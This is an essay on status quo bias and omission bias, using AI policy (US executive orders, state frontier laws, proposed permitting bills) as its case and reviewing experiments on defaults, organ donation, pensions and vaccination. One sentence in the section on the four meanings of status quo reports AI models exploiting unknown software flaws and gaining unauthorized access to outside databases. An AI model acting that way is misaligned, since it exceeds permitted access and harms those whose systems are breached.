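# Status quo defaults and omission bias in governing transformative technology

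## What counts as doing nothing in technology policy

A default is what happens if the person or body entitled to decide does nothing. Every technology policy has one, even if nobody has written the policy down. Psychologists have studied two tendencies that affect how people treat defaults. Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it already exists, beyond what its merits justify. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction as less bad than equal harm from action, or to prefer inaction for that reason. Both ideas assume that people can identify the existing option and what counts as inaction. Experimenters define these in a laboratory, but they are harder to identify in technology policy because the technology keeps changing while the authorities wait.

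Artificial intelligence (AI) is a current example. In most countries, a company needs no permit to train a more capable AI model than any it has built before. If no legislature, agency or court acts, development continues.

In the United States, a company may make and release AI models unless a regulator stops it, and this default is now in writing. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under a later clause, quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier likened the oversight they were planning to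 an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the opposite default to new drugs, which a company may not sell until the agency approves them.

Laws covering frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly keep the default that developers can train a model without a permit. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals and lists four duties common to all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the risks of the developer's models and taking measures to reduce those risks. None of these duties is to get a permit before training, and the European Union's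 AI Act does not require one either.

### Acts, omissions and defaults

Here, an act is something a party does to start, stop or change a course of events. An omission occurs when a party doesn't do something it had the power to do. If a company trains an AI model and no government intervenes, the national legislature has made an omission because it could have intervened, but a town council with no authority over AI training has not.

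An omission can be a decision. In *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, a review of the psychology of action and inaction, Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) note that people sometimes read omissions as "non-decisions". In politics, that reading is often wrong. In 2025, for example, the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and decided against it.

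Doing nothing often keeps things as they are, but sometimes it lets them change. Suppose someone who is not an organ donor receives a form that enrols everyone who does not object. For that person, the status quo is not being a donor, and the default is becoming one. Ritov and Baron used a similar case in a 1992 experiment that Feldman and colleagues describe. An investment manager was going to move an investor's money unless the investor objected, so the investor had to speak up to keep the money where it was.

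In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have imposed much heavier duties on AI developers than the state's present law does. Under the California constitution, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes by the deadline becomes law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, but if he had done nothing, California's rules would have changed.

### Four meanings of "status quo"

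When people say that they want to keep the status quo in AI, they could be referring to any of these:

- The present state of the world: what AI models can do now, and how far people and firms rely on them.
- The direction in which that state is moving: each generation of models is more capable than the last.
- The rule in force: companies may train models without permission, subject to some duties of disclosure.
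- What a particular actor is already doing: a company's running programme of training, say, or a government office's habit of reviewing models before release.

For a technology that has stopped changing, the first three hardly differ. Bicycles are much the same every year, so leaving bicycle law alone also leaves the world of bicycles alone. With AI, the three do differ. The state of the world is roughly like a car's position, and the direction is like its velocity. If the driver touches nothing, the car keeps moving. Similarly, leaving the rule alone leaves the direction alone, at least as far as the law can affect it, so the state of the world changes quickly.

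AI can change quickly while the rules on training it stay the same. Companies in California could train new models without a permit both before and after the state passed its current frontier AI law, S.B. 53, in September 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes striking advances in AI over the following year, in fields from mathematics to coding. Some risks that had been hypothetical were also documented in that period. Models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

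Someone who wants to preserve the present state of the world and someone who wants to preserve the present rules should want opposite policies. The first should want a fairly drastic new law, perhaps the bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permitting process for work on "advanced" AI. The person who wants to preserve the present rules should want Congress to reject the bill. Each can sincerely claim to be the cautious one and accuse the other of experimenting on society.

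Even the pause would preserve only part of the status quo. People would keep finding new uses for existing models, and developers in other countries could continue development. The sponsors seem to recognise the second problem, since their bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

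Some people also defend the current direction of change. They are content for AI to improve but want it to do so at about the present pace. Leaving the existing rule alone may not preserve that pace, which could rise if AI systems take over more of AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that under a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act, a federal body could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This new rule might be meant to keep AI improving at its present pace.

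The rule in force and what an actor is already doing can also differ, as they have in the United States over the release of models (as distinct from their training). The rules don't require approval for release, but the June order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

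In practice, officials have gone further. In June the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The company had to take both offline, Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Later that month, Gao adds, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

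So "keep the status quo on releases" can mean keeping the written rule or keeping the current practice, and the two conflict. Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach. The bill would change the written rule to match the practice. Someone who wanted to keep the written rule and have it mean what it appears to mean would have to ask officials to stop the practice.

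Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which a government that responds too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks. Delay here means leaving the rule unchanged while the technology changes. If the technology also stayed the same, delay would be much less risky, because the legislature could study it for five years and then regulate what it had studied.

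### Whose inaction

When a government permits a developer to train a model, the training is an act by the developer and an omission by the government. "We let it happen" may therefore be accurate when a minister says it but misleading when a chief executive does. People tend to assign less blame for omissions, so if a discussion of AI policy refers only to "society" doing nothing, the developer's act can be judged as leniently as the government's omission.

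The same split between acting and omitting appears inside each party. Engineers who start a training run act, while a board of directors that could have cancelled it does not. In the US government, Congress had passed none of the three serious frontier AI bills before it as of early December 2026, while the executive branch had been intervening in releases since June. A government can also act on one question and omit on another. California has required frontier developers to disclose their safety practices but has let each company decide whether to train a given model.

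An omission may also follow from an earlier act. In January 2025, as Gao recounts, President Trump revoked the previous administration's order that AI companies run safety tests and share the results. When federal officials now leave developers alone, they are following lighter rules that resulted from that decision. So although the government's part in any single training run can fairly be called an omission, the word poorly describes its AI policy as a whole.

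Continuing an activity is harder to classify as action or inaction than starting one. Feldman and colleagues point out that in studies of people who keep putting money into a failing project, either continuing or stopping can count as the action, depending on the description. A company that already trains one model after another is in much the same position. Whether such a company chooses to keep racing, meaning developing AI as fast as competition seems to require, needs a separate argument.

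The same omission can have opposite effects under different laws. If a federal AI regulator existed but never wrote any rules, companies would go on training models under present law. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the pause would continue, because it ends only once the regulator's rules are in place.

### Three questions to ask about a default

Three questions are usually enough to determine what doing nothing means in a particular case: who must act to get a different result, by when they must act, and what happens if they do not.

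A lease that renews itself is a simple example. Suppose a tenant's one-year lease ends on 30 June and renews for another year unless the tenant or the landlord gives notice 60 days ahead. Whoever wants to end the lease must act by 1 May, and if neither does, the tenant owes another year's rent. Without the renewal clause, a tenant who wants to stay must agree a new lease before 30 June, and if nobody acts, the tenant loses the right to the flat. Whether a tenant who does nothing stays or leaves therefore depends on the renewal clause.

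The lease also shows how the state of the world can change while the rule stays the same. If the rent starts at $1,000 a month and rises by 5% at each renewal, a tenant who stays silent through ten renewals will pay $1,000 × 1.05¹⁰, or about $1,629 a month, even though the terms of the contract have never changed.

What counts as doing nothing differs considerably among AI policy arrangements. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of an existing accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards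 and board reviews. The table compares this accord with present law and two of the bills.

| Arrangement | Who must act | By when | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training under present US law | Congress, if it wants to limit training | No date | Training goes on |
| The accord on external auditors | The six companies | 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty, since the accord is nonbinding |
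| The Sanders and Casar bill, if it passed | The new regulator | No date | Advanced development stays paused |
| The SAFE AI Act, if it passed, in its first 18 months | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | At any time | Development goes on, because most of the bill's measures are not yet in effect |

The first row has no date, which makes the omission hard to see. Congress has no deadline to miss, so its members never have to go on record as having left the rule alone. The accord does have a deadline, and everyone will know on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditors, but there is no penalty under the accord for a company that hasn't. Such a company does risk losing the White House's goodwill. After the interventions of June, a developer with a model to release may take that risk seriously.

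## Status quo bias and default effects

People often have good reasons for keeping what they have. Someone who has used the same bank for twenty years may have compared it with others and found it the best. The fact that people rarely switch therefore doesn't show that they are biased. To detect status quo bias, an experimenter has to offer the same options to similar groups and change only which option is already in place.

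Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for status quo bias with a questionnaire for 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked how they would invest an inheritance from a great-uncle, with four options: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury securities and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance was a sum of money. In the other versions, it was a portfolio with a large part already in one of the four investments, and the student could keep that investment or switch. The question stated that taxes and commissions on a switch would be insignificant. Each student saw only one version.

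In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. When the great-uncle's money was already in municipal bonds, 47% kept it there. When it was in something else, only 21% moved it into the bonds.

The groups were small (just 19 students saw the version with the bonds already in place), but the pattern recurred. Six questions of this type allowed 66 comparisons. In 46 of them, an option was most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular as an alternative to the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results with a straight line:

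S = 17.7 + 0.83 × N

Here N is the percentage of people who choose an option in the neutral version, and S is the percentage who choose it when it is the status quo. Being the status quo helps unpopular options most. It raises the percentage from 10% to 26%, from 50% to about 59% (17.7 + 41.5), and from 90% to about 92%.

The students were answering hypothetical questions and earned nothing for a good answer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also compared the real choices of new members of health and retirement plans with those of people who had joined earlier, and found substantial bias there too. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questionnaire's scenarios with two groups of just over 300 Americans recruited online, and found strong support for the bias in three of them.

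### Organ donation

Every student in the 1988 experiments had to choose an option, but a default takes effect even if a person makes no choice. Researchers therefore measure the default effect as how much more often people end up with an option when it is the default.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues note in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019) that teachers of default effects often start with organ donation and a 2003 study by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Of those told that residents there were not donors unless they signed up, 42% agreed to donate. The figure was 82% among those told that residents were donors unless they objected, and 79% among those who had to choose with no default.

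The third group, which had to choose without a default, consented at close to the 82% rate seen when donation was the default, so that default added almost nothing. Nearly all of the difference came from making non-donation the default, which roughly halved consent.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In opt-in countries, between 4% and 28% of people had registered their consent, while in opt-out countries between 86% and almost 100% had not objected. These percentages measure different things, because people who consent in an opt-in country have filled in a form, whereas the opt-out figure includes people who have never thought about the matter. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even leading behavioural scientists misinterpret the figures, and quotes Dan Ariely describing them as showing how many people are willing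 to donate.

Recorded consent does not always lead to a donation. Families object, doctors hesitate to rely on a default, and some organs match no available patient. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donors between 1991 and 2001. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, they estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out laws and 14.1 under opt-in laws. The donor rate was therefore about 16% higher under opt-out laws, while recorded consent was at least 58 percentage points higher. Another team, using figures for 1999 and more countries in Eastern Europe, estimated that the donor rate was 56% higher. Both estimates compare countries that may differ in ways the adjustments miss.

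*Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of opt-out organ donation laws, treats the default as one factor among many and recommends that governments invest in the hospitals and staff needed for transplants. The default determines what a register records, but a donation also depends on what relatives and surgeons do afterwards.

### Pensions

The evidence on pensions comes from employees' actual savings decisions. In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a retirement savings plan run by the employer. Before then, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. Afterwards, new employees who did nothing contributed 3% of their pay to a low-risk money market fund. They could leave the plan or change the rate at any time.

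Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after it, when both groups had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. The company had dropped a one-year waiting period on the same date, but they checked this separately and found that it made hardly any difference. The participation gap between white and black employees shrank from over 20 percentage points to 7.

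The default also kept many people at a low savings rate. Among participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3% of pay, a rate that only about a tenth of other participants had picked. Some of those contributing 3% would have joined anyway and saved more. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%.

Multiplying participation by the average contribution gives a rough average saving rate for all employees, including those who saved nothing. This rate rose from about 2.7% of pay (0.37 × 7.4%) before the change to about 3.8% (0.86 × 4.4%) after it. Participation more than doubled, but the saving rate rose by only about two-fifths.

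In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues also found that participation exceeded 85% at three large firms, but that savers clustered at a low default savings rate. In 2024, Choi and several co-authors estimated a smaller long-run effect on savings than the early studies had suggested, partly because workers change jobs and withdraw their money.

### How large the average effect is

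Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. On average, opt-out defaults raised results by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the results followed a bell curve, the average person in the opt-out group would rank above about 75% of the opt-in group. In yes-or-no choices, the effect was 27 percentage points, so if 40% of people would opt in to something, about 67% would stay in when they had to opt out.

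Few real defaults will have exactly this effect. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default clearly backfired. Chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the variation between results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and seemingly smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold their environmental preferences more strongly. An official who expects a new default to have a 27-point effect could easily be wrong by 20 points in either direction.

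Publication bias is another reason for caution, because journals tend to accept striking results more readily than null ones, which can inflate the average effect across published studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found, if anything, a shortage of studies with large effects. When they filled in the eight results that seemed to be missing, the average rose to 0.80. They warn, though, that such tests are less reliable when results vary as much as these do.

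The evidence is weaker for nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. In 2022 a much larger meta-analysis, which covered defaults along with techniques such as reminders and labels, reported a small to medium average effect. Critics reanalysed its data the same year and found little or no average effect after correcting for publication bias. This casts serious doubt on nudging as a general method, but less on defaults, which belonged to the group of techniques with the largest effects in the original analysis. The pension results are also hard to attribute to publication bias, because they come from the full records of several employers and the jump in participation is so large.

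### Why defaults work, and when they should fail

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms. They can operate together, but each predicts that defaults will fail under different conditions.

Effort is one explanation for default effects. Accepting a default takes no work, while changing it may take a form, a phone call or some hard thinking. If effort were the only cause, defaults would stop mattering once switching became easy or the stakes justified the trouble. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, switching took one mouse click, yet the two defaults still produced a gap of 40 percentage points, so something besides physical effort must have contributed. The effort of thinking is harder to rule out. White and colleagues (2021) found in *The Limits of Defaults* that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer.

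Jachimowicz and colleagues compared the mechanisms by having two trained coders rate how far each study's design was likely to have triggered each one. The ratings for effort did not predict the size of the default effect. This is weak evidence against effort as a mechanism, because few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary this. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

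People may take a default as an implied recommendation from whoever set it. Madrian and Shea concluded that many employees took their company's default fund as advice on where to invest. If so, a default should fail when people distrust whoever set it or think they know better. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which distrust weakened defaults. In their own analysis, defaults had larger effects in the studies that coders rated higher for implied recommendation.

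This mechanism need not involve any mistake. A new employee who knows nothing about investing and assumes the company has taken advice may reasonably accept the default fund. Even the student with the great-uncle might have thought the great-uncle knew something about municipal bonds.

People may treat the default as a reference point and judge other options as gains or losses relative to it. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) links status quo bias to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. For example, someone offered a job with a higher salary and a longer commute may turn it down because losing the time matters more to them than gaining the money. Yet if they already had that job, the same person would not give up the extra money to get the time back.

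If this is right, defaults should keep some of their force even when switching is free and nobody has recommended anything, but they should fail when people don't regard the default as something they already have. Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions comes close to testing this. Students played the head of a consulting firm choosing between an older office building and a newer, more convenient one, with the new landlord covering all moving costs. Students whose firm was in the older building would pay an average of 10% more rent for the newer one, while those whose firm was already in the newer building wanted a 22% rent cut to leave it.

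Loss aversion may not be needed to explain such results. As *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) points out, that explanation assumes that people give more weight to losing the status quo than to gaining the alternative. People with only vague preferences might stay where they are without any sense of loss. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found less bias among people with stronger preferences, which fits this simpler account. In the meta-analysis, studies in which the default seemed to reflect the status quo did have larger effects, but the result became statistically marginal under a different estimation method.

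People also create reference points for themselves. In another of the 1988 tasks, students ran a regional airline and chose between a small and a large fleet for each of two years, with no cost for switching. In the first year, 64% of those given a good economic forecast leased the large fleet, compared with 43% of those given a bad one. For the second year, each group received the opposite forecast, and 57% of each leased the large fleet. Only 51 students took part, so the percentages are imprecise. But many of the students seem to have stuck with a decision made for conditions that no longer applied, which is a familiar problem in government.

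### Do politicians show the same bias?

One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions was a little closer to governing than the one about an imaginary inheritance. It asked students to act as a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. All of them received the same figures on how much water each side needed. The only difference was whether the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought. On average, the students gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively. A higher precedent led them to give the town more, but their average allocation rose by only about a quarter as much as the precedent did.

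Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, ran experiments with sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In the status quo experiment, 377 politicians chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which plan they presented as the status quo. Across the two versions, politicians chose the plan labeled as the status quo 67% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the label had made no difference.

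Among the politicians, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was the status quo, and 34% chose it when the 5% plan was the status quo. The status quo label therefore moved support for the 3% plan by 35 percentage points among politicians, compared with 28 points among ordinary citizens who answered the same question.

Sheffer and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do. In *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose the plan labelled as the status quo, and the margins of error overlap. In Belgium, which supplied two-thirds of the politicians, politicians chose it slightly less often than citizens did. Most of the overall gap comes from Canada, where the figures were 76% and 60%, but only 74 Canadian politicians answered. New Democrats made up 59% of the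 sample in that round of Canadian interviews, compared with 33% of the House of Commons.

It is safer to conclude that politicians are about as prone to the bias as everyone else. This is still important, because one might expect experience of policy to protect them. Making politicians feel more accountable for the choice lowered the share choosing the status quo from 70% to 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their views on government intervention in the economy made no clear difference either.

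The experiment tested a label rather than a default, because every politician had to choose a plan, whereas a legislature can leave a law in place for decades without choosing anything. The politicians also answered alone, about an imaginary economy, with no party leader or lobbyist to persuade them. The results are therefore good evidence about the preferences of individual members, which are one source of political inertia, but they cannot show how much of the inertia in real legislatures comes from those preferences.

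### Which mechanisms could work in an institution

The effort of filling in forms and making phone calls helps explain small decisions by individual officials. A procurement officer, for example, can renew last year's software contract with one signature but would need three months to run a new tender. Such effort cannot explain why a legislature leaves a major law alone. Legislatures have staff to draft bills, and their members would hardly give up a policy they wanted because of the paperwork. The obstacles there are too little time for debate and too few votes, which are matters of procedure more than psychology.

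Inattention may be a bigger obstacle to change than paperwork. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that they always spelled out the alternatives to the status quo in their experiments, while in ordinary life people may not notice that they have a decision to make. Congress has no deadline for deciding whether AI training should need a permit, so a member who never thinks about the question helps preserve the current rule without having preferred it to any alternative.

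White and colleagues' results on decision time suggest another difference between small and large decisions. If defaults lose their advantage when people have longer to decide, they should influence a committee that has a year to consider a bill less than a minister who has an hour to approve an emergency order. This extrapolates from results on individuals, and the committee may well spend most of that year on other work.

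A default can influence members of an institution as an implied recommendation if they trust whoever set it. A newly appointed regulator, for example, may reasonably assume that predecessors had reasons for an old safety rule. The implied recommendation can have little effect on the people who wrote the rule, since they already know their reasons. Between rival parties, knowing who set a default may even make people less inclined to keep it. When President Trump revoked the order on AI safety tests, he presumably didn't consider his predecessor's support for the policy a reason to keep it.

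Some defaults also reflect no judgement about the technology they now govern. Companies could train AI models without a permit long before the current generation of models existed, so the original absence of a permit rule can't have expressed a judgement about them. A legislator would be wrong to read it as the considered view of earlier legislators. By contrast, the White House did take a position on licensing in the executive order of June 2026.

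Of these mechanisms, the reference point transfers most easily because it only requires people to see one option as the existing one. The experiment with politicians suggests that they respond to this much as citizens do, but the researchers chose which plan to call the status quo. In AI policy, one legislator may take the current rule as the reference point while another takes the current state of the world, so loss aversion could push them in opposite directions.

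Voting can also magnify a modest bias. Suppose 101 legislators vote independently between two policies. In a neutral setting, each legislator is equally likely to choose either policy, so each policy wins half the time. If the bias raises each member's chance of choosing the status quo to 59%, the figure from the 1988 experiments, the status quo wins about 97% of the time. Real legislators vote largely with their parties, so the effect would be smaller and would depend heavily on a few leaders. If those leaders had strong views, the effect might almost disappear.

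## Omission bias

Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so people who keep it may be attached to it or may just be reluctant to act. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question, for example, students could keep the great-uncle's municipal bonds by doing nothing. To isolate the reluctance to act, psychologists have mostly used hypothetical cases in which an action and an omission lead to similar harm.

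### Vaccines and salad dressing

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. The subjects stated the highest death rate from the vaccine they would accept and still vaccinate their own child.

A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most people set their limit well below 9. Among these reluctant respondents, the average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

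Suppose the vaccine kills 6 in 10,000 children. A parent who will accept a vaccine risk of at most 5 in 10,000 refuses it, leaving the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of death instead of 6 in 10,000. If the parents of a million children all did this, 400 more children would die (1,000,000 × 4/10,000).

People became more reluctant to vaccinate when the story was changed so that some children belonged to a "risk group", even though no test could identify these children and the overall risk was the same. They became much less reluctant when it was changed so that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the flu.

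Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, used cases with less arithmetic. In one, John, a club tennis player, is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the house salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl chooses it himself, and John, who had been about to recommend it, says nothing. In both endings, John wants Lendl to fall ill.

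Ten of the 33 subjects thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. The other 23 did not rank either ending as worse.

In another of the 1991 experiments, nobody intended harm. A disease carried a 20% risk of brain damage and the treatment a 15% risk, or the other way round, and subjects rated each option from −100 to 100. They rated doing nothing at a 15% risk above treating the patient at a 15% risk, and did the same at 20%. They also gave more ratings of exactly zero to doing nothing, as though it were not a decision. Across the experiments, subjects who judged omissions less harshly also tended to think that omissions do not cause outcomes.

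### Separating inaction from the status quo

In most early studies of status quo bias, people could keep the existing option by doing nothing but had to act to change it. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated the status quo from inaction by using stories in which change would happen unless someone stopped it. The table compares the usual arrangement with the new ones.

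| The choice | What people tended to prefer |
|---|---|
| Keep the status quo by doing nothing, or change it by acting | Keeping it |
| Keep the status quo by acting, or let it change by doing nothing | Letting it change |
| Keep the status quo by one action, or change it by another | Neither |
| Reach one new outcome by acting, or a different one by doing nothing | The outcome reached by doing nothing |

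The second row is the most informative because attachment to the status quo and reluctance to act should push people in opposite directions there. Reluctance to act had the stronger effect. Ritov and Baron concluded that the status quo bias found in earlier studies was largely omission bias.

That conclusion was a bit too strong. Another psychologist, Schweitzer, found that people favoured the status quo even when both options required action, and Baron and Ritov's own 1994 experiments also found a status quo bias independent of omission bias. So there seem to be two tendencies, which usually work together. The experiment in which politicians chose between economic plans is consistent with this, since they all had to pick a plan and the label still influenced them. But continuing with the existing plan may have felt to them like doing nothing.

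The second row of the table also best matches a legislature's position on AI, where the world changes if nobody acts. The 1992 results suggest that many people who are attached to the present state of the world would still be reluctant to support a law to preserve it. However, the subjects judged hypothetical personal decisions, and people may judge laws differently.

### How well the finding has held up

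Connolly and Reb (2003) used the subtitle of *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* to ask where the "omission" and the "bias" were. Critics have made two main complaints about the vaccine studies. One is that people hold fixed beliefs about matters of life and death, so their answers may reveal little about inaction in general. The other is that asking parents for a maximum tolerable death rate is odd when the real decision is whether to vaccinate.

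Some evidence of omission bias comes from real decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, mailed 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed omission bias in hypothetical questions were more resistant to the real vaccine. But the magazine's readers were not typical parents, and some may have given answers that fitted a decision they had already made.

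The moral scenarios avoid the complaints about vaccines, but in 1991 each person read both endings of a story, which may have prompted them to look for a difference. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) therefore repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. They registered their plan in advance and checked that participants had understood what happened. Besides the tennis match, they used a story about a witness called Ellen, who could protect a fellow townsman after a car accident either by lying to the police or by keeping quiet.

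The effect remained, with people rating the harmful action about 0.46 standard deviations more immoral than the harmful omission. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who read about an action would have rated it more immoral than about two-thirds of those who read about an omission did. People also thought the person who acted had caused the harm more directly and intended it more, and those who saw more cause and intent judged more harshly.

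So part of the effect may come from different beliefs about what the wrongdoer did and wanted. If the story left any doubt about the motive, it would be reasonable to infer more malice from a lie than from silence.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 49 effects from 21 samples. The average omission bias was 0.45 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14, a minor effect, to 0.77, a fairly large one. Some tests pointed to publication bias, but the effect persisted after most corrections for it. There is good evidence that the effect exists, but its typical size remains uncertain.

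The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame. A legislator's own reluctance to act may therefore matter less than how voters judge legislators. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) propose that people choose omissions because they know that others condemn omissions less. A minister with no omission bias could still decline to act, expecting voters to more readily forgive a disaster the government allowed than one it caused.

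### When the effect shrinks or reverses

Omission bias is strongest when things turn out badly. In a 1994 experiment, Baron and Ritov described two investors who each made 6,000 shekels, one by keeping his shares and the other by switching. Both learned that the opposite choice would have earned 10,000. Of 62 students, 42 thought the investor who kept his shares would feel better. When 6,000 was the better result, only 24 chose him and 36 chose the investor who switched. Action seems to amplify credit as well as blame, though the preference for the switcher was not statistically significant.

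The effect also depends on whether people expect action. In a case about changing a production process, Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found that people judged acting to be better than not acting when the decision-maker did not know how it would turn out. People reversed this judgment when the decision-maker learned that leaving the process alone would have worked even better. Feldman and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which an earlier loss led people to expect change, which weakened the usual tendency to regret action more than inaction and, in some conditions, reversed it. For example, a football coach who keeps the same team after a defeat has more to regret if the team loses again.

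A duty can create the same expectation. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social roles and the moral judgement of acts and omissions*, found that people distinguished less between harmful acts and harmful omissions when the person responsible had a role that carried obligations, such as being the victim's friend or holding authority. Yeung and colleagues also found signs that responsibility attached to a role changes the effect, but only after adjusting for the small number of studies.

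Duties also seem to affect how people assign causes. If some plants die because nobody watered them, everyone on Earth failed to water them, yet people attribute the deaths to the neighbour who promised to water them. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) discusses this pattern.

### What this predicts for a regulator

A regulator is much like the neighbour who made the promise. If these findings carry over from individuals to agencies, people should judge an aviation regulator that failed to ground a dangerous aircraft nearly as harshly as one that ordered a dangerous repair. They should be more lenient towards a legislature, which could act on thousands of problems but has promised to act on few specific ones. Giving a named agency the job of preventing serious harm from AI would then lead people to judge its officials more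 harshly for inaction, even if it gave them no new powers.

However, the content of the duty matters. An agency whose duty is to keep unsafe products off the market can fulfil it, in a narrow sense, by approving nothing, and its officials may also fear blame for approving something harmful. Under a rule that prohibits products by default, such a duty would therefore strengthen the bias towards inaction. An agency with a duty to make useful products available would neglect that duty if it left applications undecided.

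Past behaviour can also create expectations. Feldman and colleagues report that a person's usual behaviour, the demands of the situation and the approval of others each affect whether action seems normal, and that these effects add up. US officials have been intervening in the release of AI models since June 2026. If they now allowed the release of a powerful model without examining it, and it did serious damage, people might well see that as a lapse, even though the written rules require no approval. Congress has never had such a practice, so its inaction would not depart from one.

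All this assumes that people notice the omission. Investigators can trace an aircraft crash to a missed inspection, but a fraud that an AI model made slightly easier may never be traced to anyone. Subjects in the experiments learn exactly who could have prevented the harm, while voters often have no way to find out.

### Is it a bias?

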